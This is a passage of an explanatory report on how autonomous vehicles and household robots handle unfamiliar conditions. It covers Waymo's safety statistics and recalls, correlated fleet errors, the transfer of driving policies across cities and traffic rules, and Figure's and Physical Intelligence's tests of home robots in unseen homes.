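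The categories overlap more than the table suggests. The school-bus error began with a wrong explanation, because the car inferred that it was obstructing somebody. Waymo's correction changed the ranking, so that waiting for the bus comes before clearing the way. The car can then stay put even if it still makes the wrong inference, but the same inference could still cause trouble beside a vehicle that engineers haven't ranked.

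Only some of the cases are clearly distribution shift. A particular flooded road may well have been unlike anything in the training data, but school buses are a daily sight in American cities. In the first example in the school bus report, a software change caused the robotaxi to misunderstand a familiar scene.

### How often do robotaxis crash?

The most relevant peer-reviewed comparison is a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which covers 56.7 million miles the company's cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than they would expect from human drivers over the same distance. There were also 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer with other vehicles at junctions.

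The calculation divides crashes by miles driven and compares the result with a human rate for similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must send to NHTSA, while the human figures come mostly from police records. Since people don't report every crash to the police, the researchers raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones. The size of the reduction therefore depends partly on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported.

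Waymo has since reported similar figures. In September 2026, according to Rivers, the company said its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Earlier, based on 170 million miles, it had said its cars were "13 times safer" than people in crashes involving pedestrians. That is a reduction of about 92% (1 − 1/13), the same as in the peer-reviewed study.

Waymo has an interest in these results, so evidence from others matters. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Claims are a useful check because, unlike crash counts, they reflect who was to blame. However, the researchers included Waymo employees.

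In an independent 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida matched about 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated and assisted vehicles did better in most conditions, but about five times worse at dawn and dusk and about two times worse in turns. The study lacked mileage data and combined robotaxis with cars that a person supervises, so it is weak evidence about how safe current Waymo vehicles are.

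Raw crash counts can mislead because they don't account for distance driven or fault. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, but Waymo also runs most of the state's robotaxis. In Los Angeles, the number of accidents involving Waymo tripled in a year as its fleet grew, while the Los Angeles Times found from federal data that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

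Waymo's cars probably have fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate, though the exact reduction is less certain. Average human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many people in older cars without automatic braking, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

Bad weather may also skew the comparison in Waymo's favour. When the company suspends service because of flooding, its record leaves out the most difficult miles. Many human drivers stay at home too, but the human record still includes the crashes of those who go out.

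The peer-reviewed figures also provide little evidence about freeway safety, because the data end in January 2025, ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. They measure the whole service, including the remote staff who answer requests from the cars, rather than the driving policy alone. Deaths are rarer still, and how many miles it takes to compare death rates is a separate problem.

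### Why a safer car can keep making strange mistakes

Crash rates mostly measure performance in common situations, because most crashes happen there. A robotaxi watches in every direction all the time and never drives drunk. These advantages help at thousands of ordinary junctions and can outweigh poor judgement in a few unusual places.

In an invented example, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, of which 3.9 happen in ordinary traffic and 0.1 in unusual situations such as closed lanes. A robotaxi has only a fifth as many crashes in ordinary traffic but five times as many in unusual situations. Its total is

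3.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

The robotaxis' rate is 68% below the human rate. Passengers would be safer in a robotaxi on average, but freeway repair workers would have good reason to prefer human drivers.

Most of the misreadings also never enter the crash statistics. A trip counts as safe if the car passes a school bus while no child is crossing, or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses. That ability does protect people, but a worker behind a truck or a child behind a bus may come into view too late for any driver to stop.

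The lack of collisions on closed freeways is only mildly reassuring, since there were few incidents. Even if each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of causing a collision, eleven entries in a row would end without one about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore compatible with an unacceptably high risk per entry, though the actual risk could be far lower.

The incidents are rare compared with the size of the service. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or nearly 3 million between 1 October and 9 November, so eleven closed-lane incidents is about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips stay on city streets. The public crash comparisons don't include a matching rate for human drivers, who also enter closed lanes and pass school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before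 deciding on the 2025 recall.

A low average rate doesn't settle whether the cars should be on freeways, because regulators also care about where the risk is concentrated. Road workers rely on cones to keep traffic out. If seven of a company's cars drive through one set of cones in an evening, the workers there are not protected by the company's low rate of hitting people at junctions.

### One policy in thousands of cars

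Waymo's errors often come in groups: five cars in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three near Burlingame in November. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a scene that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, because each has learned separately and pays attention to different things.

Suppose seven cars pass a closure, each with a 1% chance of misreading it. The expected number of mistakes is 0.07 whether the cars share a policy or not. But the variance of that number is

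n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of cars, p is the chance that each makes a mistake, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If the drivers err independently, ρ is 0. If the cars always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and the variance is seven times as large.

With independent drivers, the chance that at least one enters the closed lane is about 7%, and the chance that all seven do is one in a hundred trillion. With a fully shared error, all seven enter in one case out of 100, and nobody enters in the other 99. The shared policy therefore makes bad evenings less frequent but much worse.

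Real cars fall somewhere in between. They arrive at different moments, with different vehicles around them, and a lorry may hide a sign from one car but not another. The route planner may also send many cars to the same closure, so incidents can cluster there even if the cars don't share an error. It isn't clear how many other Waymo cars passed these construction zones correctly on the same days, so nobody can calculate ρ from the published incidents.

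Grouped errors also provide less statistical information than the same number of independent errors. If the three cars on 5 November met essentially the same situation, and so did the three on 9 November, the eleven collision-free entries are more like seven separate tests. The highest collision risk per entry that would still fit the record then rises from 24% to about 35%.

Software updates spread errors in a similar way. Within weeks, the August 2025 release introduced the same new error in interpreting school buses to thousands of cars. A safety record over 170 million miles averages many versions of the software, so it may not describe the latest one.

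Shared software helps when engineers find the right correction. Waymo updated every affected car for school buses in 12 days, and no government could retrain three thousand human drivers that quickly. But if the correction covers only some of the ways a car can misread a bus, every car in the fleet will keep making the other mistakes. Many cars can also get stuck at once in an emergency that affects a whole city, such as the San Francisco blackout.

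## Do driving systems carry over to new places and traffic rules?

Driving systems carry over to new places only in part. In published tests, planners trained in one city make larger errors in another, and language models often recognise a foreign road sign but get the local rule wrong. Waymo therefore prepares for each city separately before it removes the driver. Wayve, a British company, and Tesla want to avoid most of that preparation, but in Europe their systems still need a person behind the wheel.

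### Snow, laws and manners

A change of weather or scenery is mostly covariate shift. Snow alters nearly every pixel of a street scene, but a red light still means stop. The car must still notice the slippery surface and act on it. A car braking from 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.7) and about 49 metres on packed snow (0.2). Other drivers also behave differently in snow. On a three-lane road they may follow two sets of ruts, and a car that keeps exactly to the lanes on its map would then obstruct them.

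Traffic laws cause concept shift when they require different actions in the same scene in different places. Local customs also cause it, but no handbook lists them. When two cars meet on a street with parked cars on both sides, the drivers use small signals to settle who waits or reverses. For example, flashing the headlights can mean "after you" in one country and "out of my way" in another.

There is little evidence on how well driving systems handle local driving customs. In *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*, Cook mentions a Tesla in Slovenia that reversed beside a cliff to let traffic pass. That is a good response, but a single case can't show how often the system responds well in such situations.

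### A red light and an empty road to the right

Suppose a car needs to turn right at a red light, and the road to the right is empty. In most of the United States it may stop and then turn. In New York City and much of Europe it has to wait for green.

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares San Francisco with New York. In San Francisco, a driver may turn right on a red light unless a sign forbids it, while in New York a driver may do so only if a sign permits it. A better camera can't help at a junction without a sign, because nothing there shows which rule applies.

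In a hypothetical example, 90 of every 100 such scenes in the training data come from places that allow the turn, 10 come from New York, which does not, and drivers always turn when it is allowed. A policy that receives only the image learns that turning is correct 90% of the time, so it will turn in New York too. More recordings in the same proportions would reinforce this pattern.

Adding the car's location to the input removes the conflict, since

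p(turn | image, San Francisco) = 1 and p(turn | image, New York) = 0

This works only for cities in the training data. A policy trained without examples from a third city can't infer that city's rule from its name, so engineers have to supply the rule itself, for instance by storing it for each junction on a map.

They could also have the car wait at every red light, which is legal everywhere and at worst annoys the drivers behind. But many rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, have no cautious option that works everywhere.

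### How much does a planner lose in a new city?

Most transfer tests use nuScenes, because its recordings come from both Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, a planner trained only on Boston and tested in three districts of Singapore. The error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and a collision means that the planned path runs into a recorded object.

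| Tested in | Error | Collisions | Error after adaptation | Collisions after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |

The error roughly doubled in Singapore. Letting the model adjust itself while running in the new district recovered 10% to 36% of the lost accuracy. Collisions were five times as common in Holland Village as in Queenstown, so shifts can be quite different even within one city.

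The absolute figures depend heavily on the set-up. *RoCA* (2025) also tested SparseDrive on the transfer from Boston to Singapore and found an error of only 0.544 metres, which its method reduced to 0.492.

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured perception separately from planning. It compared models trained on Singapore alone with models trained on both Singapore and Boston, testing all of them in Boston. The models trained on both cities scored 76.0 at marking out the road and the objects on it, while those trained on Singapore alone scored 43.5, which is 43% lower. The planner's collision rate differed proportionally much less, at 0.373% with training on both cities and 0.442% with Singapore alone.

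This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of changing cities. The Singapore models had fewer than half as many training examples, and the training data for the models trained on both cities may have included some of the Boston test scenes.

Qian and colleagues then tried to remove the difference in appearance by generating images that kept the street layout of a recorded scene but looked like Boston, and training on those first. This recovered less than a quarter of the lost perception score. The planner's collision rate fell to 0.350%, lower than that of the planner trained on both cities, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

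All these tests are open-loop, so they can't show what happens after the car drifts to the wrong side of the road. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). They trained a policy to imitate human driving in 3,200 short Boston scenarios, then had it control every moving car in 800 simulated scenes from Singapore. A car succeeded if it reached its goal within nine seconds.

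The Boston policy succeeded 42% of the time. In more than half of its failures, the car left the road. A policy trained in Singapore and tested in Boston kept driving on the left, and in one scene it caused a head-on crash.

The change of city explains only part of this poor result. A policy cloned from the same number of Singapore scenarios succeeded in 55% of the Singapore tests, so the change of city lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points. The rest of the shortfall would have occurred without the change, probably because 3,200 scenarios are too few for cloning.

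### Practising on the new city's map

Wang and colleagues then let the Boston policy practise by self-play on a map of Singapore, without any recordings of Singaporean drivers. The policy earned a reward for reaching the goal and incurred penalties for colliding, leaving the road, or straying from the human driving it had learned in Boston. After a billion steps, which took 72 hours of graphics processor time, versions of the policy succeeded in 87% to 94% of cases.

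The same amount of practice on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore. *TerraZero* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a policy trained entirely by self-play on maps of several American cities. Its training included no left-hand traffic, but its driving in Singapore scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. The American-trained policy had apparently learned to follow the lane directions on the map instead of keeping to the right.

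The two results are consistent if a policy can tell from a map which side of the road to drive on. A policy that copies Boston drivers can succeed in training by always keeping right, a shortcut of the kind Geirhos and colleagues describe. *TerraZero* attributes its result to random variation in how the simulated cars handle and to a reward for progress along the car's current road, neither of which favours the left or the right.

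A map doesn't contain everything, though. Wang and colleagues use a reward that covers goals, collisions and leaving the road, so a policy couldn't learn from it whether to turn on red. They also say that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map, and their measure of realism doesn't directly assess horns, signals or courtesy gestures.

### Giving the car the rulebook

Li and colleagues' system, LLaDA, was an early attempt to supply written rules as text. It needs no training, and works in four steps:

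1. A driver or a planning program states the plan in words, such as "turn right", along with the location and anything unexpected, such as a honking car.
2. The language model GPT-4 picks one or two keywords.
3. The system finds the paragraphs of the local driver's handbook that contain those keywords.
4. GPT-4 revises the plan in light of those paragraphs, and the planner draws a new path.

In the New York example, LLaDA changes "turn right on red" to "do not turn". But when Li and colleagues trained a planner on Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston, LLaDA reduced the average error only from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and collisions from 0.58% to 0.56%. Few ordinary scenes depend on a rule that differs between the two cities, so even perfect knowledge of traffic law probably wouldn't improve the results of such a test much. LLaDA was also too slow to run in a moving car, and it depended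 on accurate descriptions of the scene.

*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) selects scenes where traffic rules do matter. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions cover China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the model has to work out the country from clues such as number plates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97% of the American perception questions correctly but only 16% of the Japanese ones. When the researchers gave it the relevant rule, its Japanese score rose to 82%. The model evidently detected Japan's triangular stop sign but misinterpreted it without the rule.

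Ma and colleagues also tested three models without the images:

| Model | Image only | Rule only | Image and rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 45.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 65.5% | 77.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 64.6% | 77.7% | 47.2% |

All three models did better with the rule and no picture than with the picture and no rule. But the researchers had already picked the right clause for each question, which is a large part of the task. When given a rule that didn't match the scene, the models tended to follow it anyway, and their scores dropped. Giving them the handbooks of all six countries didn't reliably work better than giving them only the relevant clause. A car would therefore need a reliable way to find the clause that applies.

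Identifying the country should be easier on the road than in this test, since a car can get its position from satellites. The benchmark *DriveCombo* (2026) skips this step by naming the jurisdiction in every question, so that models reason under the right country's rules.

A model can also learn the rules through training. Ma and colleagues trained models to give the same answers without the handbook as they gave with it, which raised InternVL3-8B's score from 61.0% to 77.3%. But the training covered all six countries, so the result doesn't show whether the method would help in a country left out of training. The study also tested small open models on question answering, and a larger model might already know more of the rules.

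*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a stricter method. Its developers translated parts of Britain's Highway Code covering speed, following distance and priority into logical rules. One model turns the camera image into true-or-false statements, and a reasoning program uses them to check whether a proposed action would break a rule. The driving model then learns from the result. The check is reliable only if the statements are accurate. Li and colleagues had also argued that translating a whole traffic code into logic is impractical because it has so many rules and exceptions.

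### Preparing one city at a time

Waymo restricts its operational design domain to areas it has prepared. According to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*, the company first maps the streets and sets up the software for local lights and traffic controls. Its cars then drive for months with a specialist on board. Waymo next tests them with nobody at the wheel, then offers rides to employees and finally to the public. It had reached the driverless tests in Detroit by autumn 2026, about a year after the cars arrived.

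Waymo opened driverless rides in Denver in September to people invited from a waiting list, within a 60-square-mile area, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. The company has trained in snow in California's mountains and northern Michigan, and has fitted a system that cleans snow and ice off the sensors. But a September launch provides no evidence about winter service. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Berkeley professor Scott Moura answered "we'll see" when asked about bad weather combined with roadworks.

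The same report describes a Waymo that drove past barricades into a Denver farmers market. A map made in advance can't show that a street is closed for a morning, and Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes show the same limit.

Waymo has announced more services abroad than it has opened. In October 2026, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year*, it aimed to launch in London by the end of the year and in Madrid and Tokyo in 2027, with Tokyo still awaiting approval. It had announced test rides in Tokyo, with human drivers, in April 2025. Until passengers ride there without a driver, Tokyo shows only how long preparation takes, which doesn't tell us how well the system transfers.

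### One model for many countries

Wayve and Tesla train on driving from many places and rely much less on local maps. If this works, they should need little more than permission to drive in a new city. Some evidence supports training on varied places. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) found that a model trained on 63,000 scenarios from two data collections predicted scenes from Miami and Austin better than one trained on 200,000 scenarios from a single collection. However, the study measured only prediction and didn't test any driving.

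Wayve's cars have carried Uber passengers in London since 3 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that the companies had permission for 15 vehicles, each with a trained operator who can take over. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, which draws on the magazine Autocar, reports that one car in Whitehall stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently treating it as the end of a queue, and the operator had to drive around it. London is Wayve's home city, so the service is a weak test of whether its driving system carries over to new places. According to Wang and colleagues, Wayve's own research suggests that its models can drive without local data in cities similar to those in training, but need new recordings where traffic is very different.

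Tesla's system has spread further, though as driver assistance. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after 18 months of testing, and by November Italy had become the twelfth European country to allow it. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), from a European road-safety organisation, gave 15 December as a possible date for an EU vote.

Much of the dispute has been about speed limits, which drivers often break. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the system let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit until RDW approved a cap of 10%. In a 30 km/h zone, the cap lowers the maximum from 45 to 33 km/h. Cook reports that in tests in Belgium, the system sped in such zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally. The system could have failed to apply local rules, but it could also have misread signs or followed the driver's chosen setting.

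Dutch authorities said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. That averages about 600 kilometres per car, with a person ready to correct every error. It isn't clear which incidents counted as relevant.

Tesla's own European study is weaker still. It compared cars driven by Tesla engineers using the system with cars driven by ordinary owners, according to Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. The engineers hadn't driven far enough to produce a crash rate, so Tesla counted things like horn use and hard braking instead.

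### Why launches are a poor test of transfer

| Place | System | Stage in autumn 2026 | Person at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Waymo | Public rides, by invitation | No |
| Detroit | Waymo | Testing | No |
| Denver | Zoox (Amazon) | Collecting winter data, no passengers | Yes, driving by hand |
| Madrid | Waymo | Preparing for 2027 | Yes |
| London | Wayve and Uber | Public rides | Yes, supervising |
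| Twelve European countries | Tesla | Approved for private cars | Yes, supervising |

Only the first two rows involve cars that drive without a person ready to take over, and both are in the United States, where Waymo has driven most. Companies also choose which cities to enter, which streets to include and when to start service. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but its data came from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, none of which gets regular snow.

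A successful launch in a new city also can't show whether the driving policy carried over or whether preparation made up for the parts that didn't. It would be useful to compare how often safety drivers intervene during a system's first weeks in a new city with how often they intervene when the same software drives similar roads in a city where it already operates. Companies can collect this data during test drives but rarely publish it.

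## How well do robots work in homes they have not seen?

Robots can now do some chores in homes they have never seen, but they fail too often to work unsupervised. In September 2026, the American robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of their chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. Waymo can spend a year preparing for a city because many thousands of rides will follow. A company that sells household robots can't prepare that much for every kitchen, so its policies have to work in new homes without being trained there first.

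### What changes from one home to the next

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. Gulf News points out that towels differ in size and material, beds in height, and rooms in lighting, flooring and dimensions. The same home also changes from day to day. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes scattered objects, narrow paths between furniture, and pillows and towels that change shape when a robot handles them.

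Most of these differences are covariate shift. A towel should end up folded whether it is thick or thin.

The right action for a robot in the same room can vary with what the occupants want and who is there. This is concept shift, and a camera may not capture anything that shows which action is right. One family keeps its shoes by the front door, while another wants them in a cupboard. A notebook on the kitchen table may hold a shared shopping list or somebody's diary. Scissors in a low drawer become a hazard when a toddler visits.

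### Thirty rented homes

Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced the test on 17 September. The company had rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no data in them beforehand. Its robots had three chores:

- Toys: put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, taking at most one minute per toy.
- Towels: fold four towels so that the corners of each nearly meet, and put them in a basket, taking at most three minutes per towel.
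- Bed: move two pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet, taking at most one minute for each pillow and each side.

Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and gave no credit for a partly finished chore, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). If a person had to step in for safety, the robot failed that trial.

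"Zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new to the robots. Figure had already trained them on the chores, fine-tuning a separate policy for each chore on data from other places. It kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of that data, and used an AI model and then human reviewers to check for overlap. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes.

All three policies started from one base model, Helix 2.5, which Figure had pretrained on a collection of human behaviour called Index. Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, reports that Index consists of videos of everyday activities from a phone app and wearable cameras, and that it grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. Figure's *Introducing Index* says the company first tried to buy such data, but vendors couldn't supply enough volume, variety or quality. Each of the three test chores makes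 up at most 1.90% of Index.

To find out how much Index contributed, Figure trained a second set of policies that started from random values. The network design, the training settings, the chore data and the tests were the same. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied these counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
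| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure reports the lower total as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. All the numbers come from the company, and Gulf News notes that they have not been independently peer-reviewed.

The test is still better evidence than a demonstration video because it has a control group and counts the failures. If the 420 trials were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about five percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider because trials in the same home share furniture and lighting.

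### How much did the human videos help?

A rise from 8% to 56% is strong evidence that Index helped, but the comparison policies were a weak baseline because they had no pretraining. Developers now usually start from a model that has already learned from images and text, as Figure did for its previous system, Helix 02. We therefore can't tell from this result whether videos of human behaviour work better than the usual starting point.

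Figure compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 on one chore. The Helix 02 policy had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 was tested in unfamiliar homes and matched the Helix 02 policy's success rate with half as much data about the chore. This is encouraging, but it compares a newer model in a harder setting with an older model in an easier one. To measure the generalisation gap, Figure would have to run the Helix 2.5 policies in the rooms where it had collected their chore data and compare their success rate there with their success rate in unfamiliar homes.

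A separate experiment trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount. The error in predicting the next action fell so regularly that Figure could forecast the error of the model trained on the most data from the errors of the others. But this is an open-loop measure, so it doesn't show how many more beds the robots would make with more training data.

Figure also says its robots step back, change their stance or walk around a whole bed to correct a bad fold. If they do this reliably, pretraining has helped with self-induced shift as well as with unfamiliar rooms. Infobae presents this as a qualitative observation, so it is weaker evidence than the counts.

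The homes tested the robots' handling of new layouts and objects much more than their judgement. Figure chose the toys, towels and bedding, and decided where everything belonged, with every toy going in the basket. In an occupied home, a child might have carefully parked toy cars along the skirting board, and the right choice could be to leave them all there.

### Physical Intelligence's robots

Physical Intelligence had tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), in homes outside its training data more than a year earlier. In the kitchens, its developers gave it general instructions, such as to put the dishes in the sink or wipe up a spill. *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, an online explainer, describes tests in three unseen homes, where the model chose its own intermediate steps and recovered from some failures. The explainer presents these results as a real advance, but not as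 evidence that the model would work anywhere.

The company's later model, π0.7, learns from more detailed prompts that describe how to do a task as well as what to do, partly through generated pictures of intermediate goals. The company reports that π0.7 can follow instructions in unseen environments, carry out multi-stage tasks with various kitchen appliances, and transfer a skill such as folding laundry to a different robot.

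These results can't be used to rank the two companies, because the homes, chores and scoring differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for particular tasks in particular settings, and that nobody should assume a skill transfers unless a test shows it. It also estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but considers this a smaller obstacle because a slow robot can work while the occupants are out.

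### What happens when the camera moves?

The causes of failure are easier to isolate in simulation. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes those tasks in seven ways, much as Fail2Drive changes driving routes. *DIVA* (2026) reports 10,030 variants in total. Under the official rules, a policy trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

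OpenVLA is an early open VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of it. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a newer policy called ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced a policy of the same name, built on a world model. These are their success rates by type of change:

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 0.8% | 56.4% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
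| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | – | 58.4% |

ABot-M0 succeeded on 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of all the variants, a generalisation gap of −17%. New lighting and backgrounds hardly affected it. The gap was −32% when the camera moved and −37% when the arm started in a different pose. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories aren't equally difficult, so the differences between them can't establish a cause.

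*ΔWAM* reports a higher overall score of 87.8%, but its figures for individual categories don't support that total. Weighted by the numbers of variants that *DIVA* lists, they would average at most about 83%, even with a perfect score for sensor noise, the one category missing from the results table. The total may come from a different mix of variants. The individual figures still show that the policy handles a new starting pose very well and a rearranged table badly.

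Moving the camera probably hurts performance so much because the standard camera always views the table from the same place. A policy can then learn a shortcut like the ones in driving models, linking positions in the image directly to arm movements without working out where anything is in the room. If the camera turns by five degrees, an object one metre away shifts in the image as though it had moved about nine centimetres, and an arm that relies on the old link would reach past a cup.

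The arm's starting pose is a separate problem. If every demonstration begins with the arm in nearly the same position, the data contain few examples of approaching the bowl from other positions.

Better handling of language doesn't fix this. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that uses separate parts to interpret instructions and produce movements, so that rewording an instruction doesn't disrupt the arm's movements. The policy ranked fourth of fourteen overall on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

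A household robot's viewpoint changes whenever it takes a step, so it can't depend on a fixed view for long. People wearing cameras also move around, which may be one reason Index helped Helix 2.5. Figure's comparison can't separate the effect of this movement from that of everything else in the videos.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

A policy can score well on a benchmark without using the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on the standard LIBERO tasks largely reflect memorised responses to fixed scenes rather than an understanding of the instruction.

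Suppose a training set has ten kitchens with one task in each. In the kitchen with the blue tiles, the instruction is always to put the mug in the sink. The tiles already identify the task, so the words add nothing:

p(action | scene, instruction) = p(action | scene)

The policy can succeed in training without learning what "mug" means. If the robot's owner later asks it to put the bowl in the sink, it will reach for the mug. The movement may be perfect, so the failure is easy to mistake for a problem with recognising objects.

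LIBERO-Plus doesn't fully test whether a policy understands its instructions. Its language variants reword the instruction but keep the task the same, so a policy that ignored language would score no lower on them. The scores of 80% to 90% in the table therefore can't show that a policy understands instructions.

With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 53.2% of the tasks in LIBERO's Goal group, compared with 80.5% to 99.0% in the other groups. Every Goal task uses the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. In the other groups, it can infer the task from the scene. The model had probably learned to match particular phrases in the Goal tasks and to rely on the scene elsewhere.

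A better test would keep the scene the same and change the instruction, because most rooms in a home contain many possible tasks. When there are dirty plates on a table, a person might want the robot to clear the table, leave it because people are still eating, or just take the knives away from the baby. A robot that always cleared the table, whatever it was told, would be right often enough to look competent.

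### Why long chores fail

Small differences in reliability at each step become large over a whole chore. Suppose a chore has ten steps, the robot must get all of them right, and its chance of success at each step is p, regardless of how the other steps go. Its chance of finishing the chore is then p¹⁰.

0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

A robot that finishes 56% of such chores therefore succeeds at about 94% of the steps. To finish 95% of the chores, it needs to cut its failure rate per step from about 5.6% to about 0.5%.

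The same calculation can be applied to Figure's results. The robots had their lowest success rate, 40%, with toys, but each trial had about 14 of them, so the robots put away about 94% of individual toys. With four towels, a 62% success rate implies only 89% per towel, so towels seem to be the harder objects. Pretraining raised the rate per toy from about 81% to 94%, which made the whole chore eight times as likely to succeed.

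However, the steps in a real home aren't independent. A robot might finish every chore in a spacious flat but fail every time in a cramped one because it can't get past the sofa. Its average success per step would then be a poor guide to what needs fixing, because more practice at folding laundry wouldn't help it move around furniture.

The calculation also assumes that the robot has only one attempt at each step. If a robot succeeds at a step 93% of the time, always notices a failure and can try once more, its success rate for that step rises to 99.5%, since 1 − 0.07² ≈ 0.995. Teaching robots to recover from failures may therefore make them reliable sooner than perfecting each movement would. Retrying doesn't help when the first failure can't be undone, such as when the robot drops a wine glass and it breaks.

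### Remembering where the dishwasher is

During long chores, a robot also loses sight of things it needs. Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics told WFTV that many robot models work well over short periods but have little effective memory. To put a plate away, for example, a robot has to take it from the dining table, find the dishwasher and remember where the plates go.

A robot holding a plate in a hallway may see only two doors, and its latest camera image can't show which one leads to the dishwasher. If the robot remembers passing the kitchen on the left, it can tell which door to take. Similarly, a few seconds of video can help a car tell a flagger from a hitchhiker.

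Canberk's team gives its model a 3D map of the home, which stays available while the robot works. They trained the model on room scans from more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data. They wanted the robot to learn how to use a map, so that it could use the map of a home it had never visited. Canberk says this made the robot's work in unseen homes more coherent, but he gave no success rates in the interview.

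A robot's map of a home goes out of date, so the robot has to predict which objects are probably where they were yesterday, such as a dishwasher, and which probably aren't, such as a mug. If a chair blocks its route, whether it should move the chair or go around depends on who put the chair there and why.

### Hot pans and private letters

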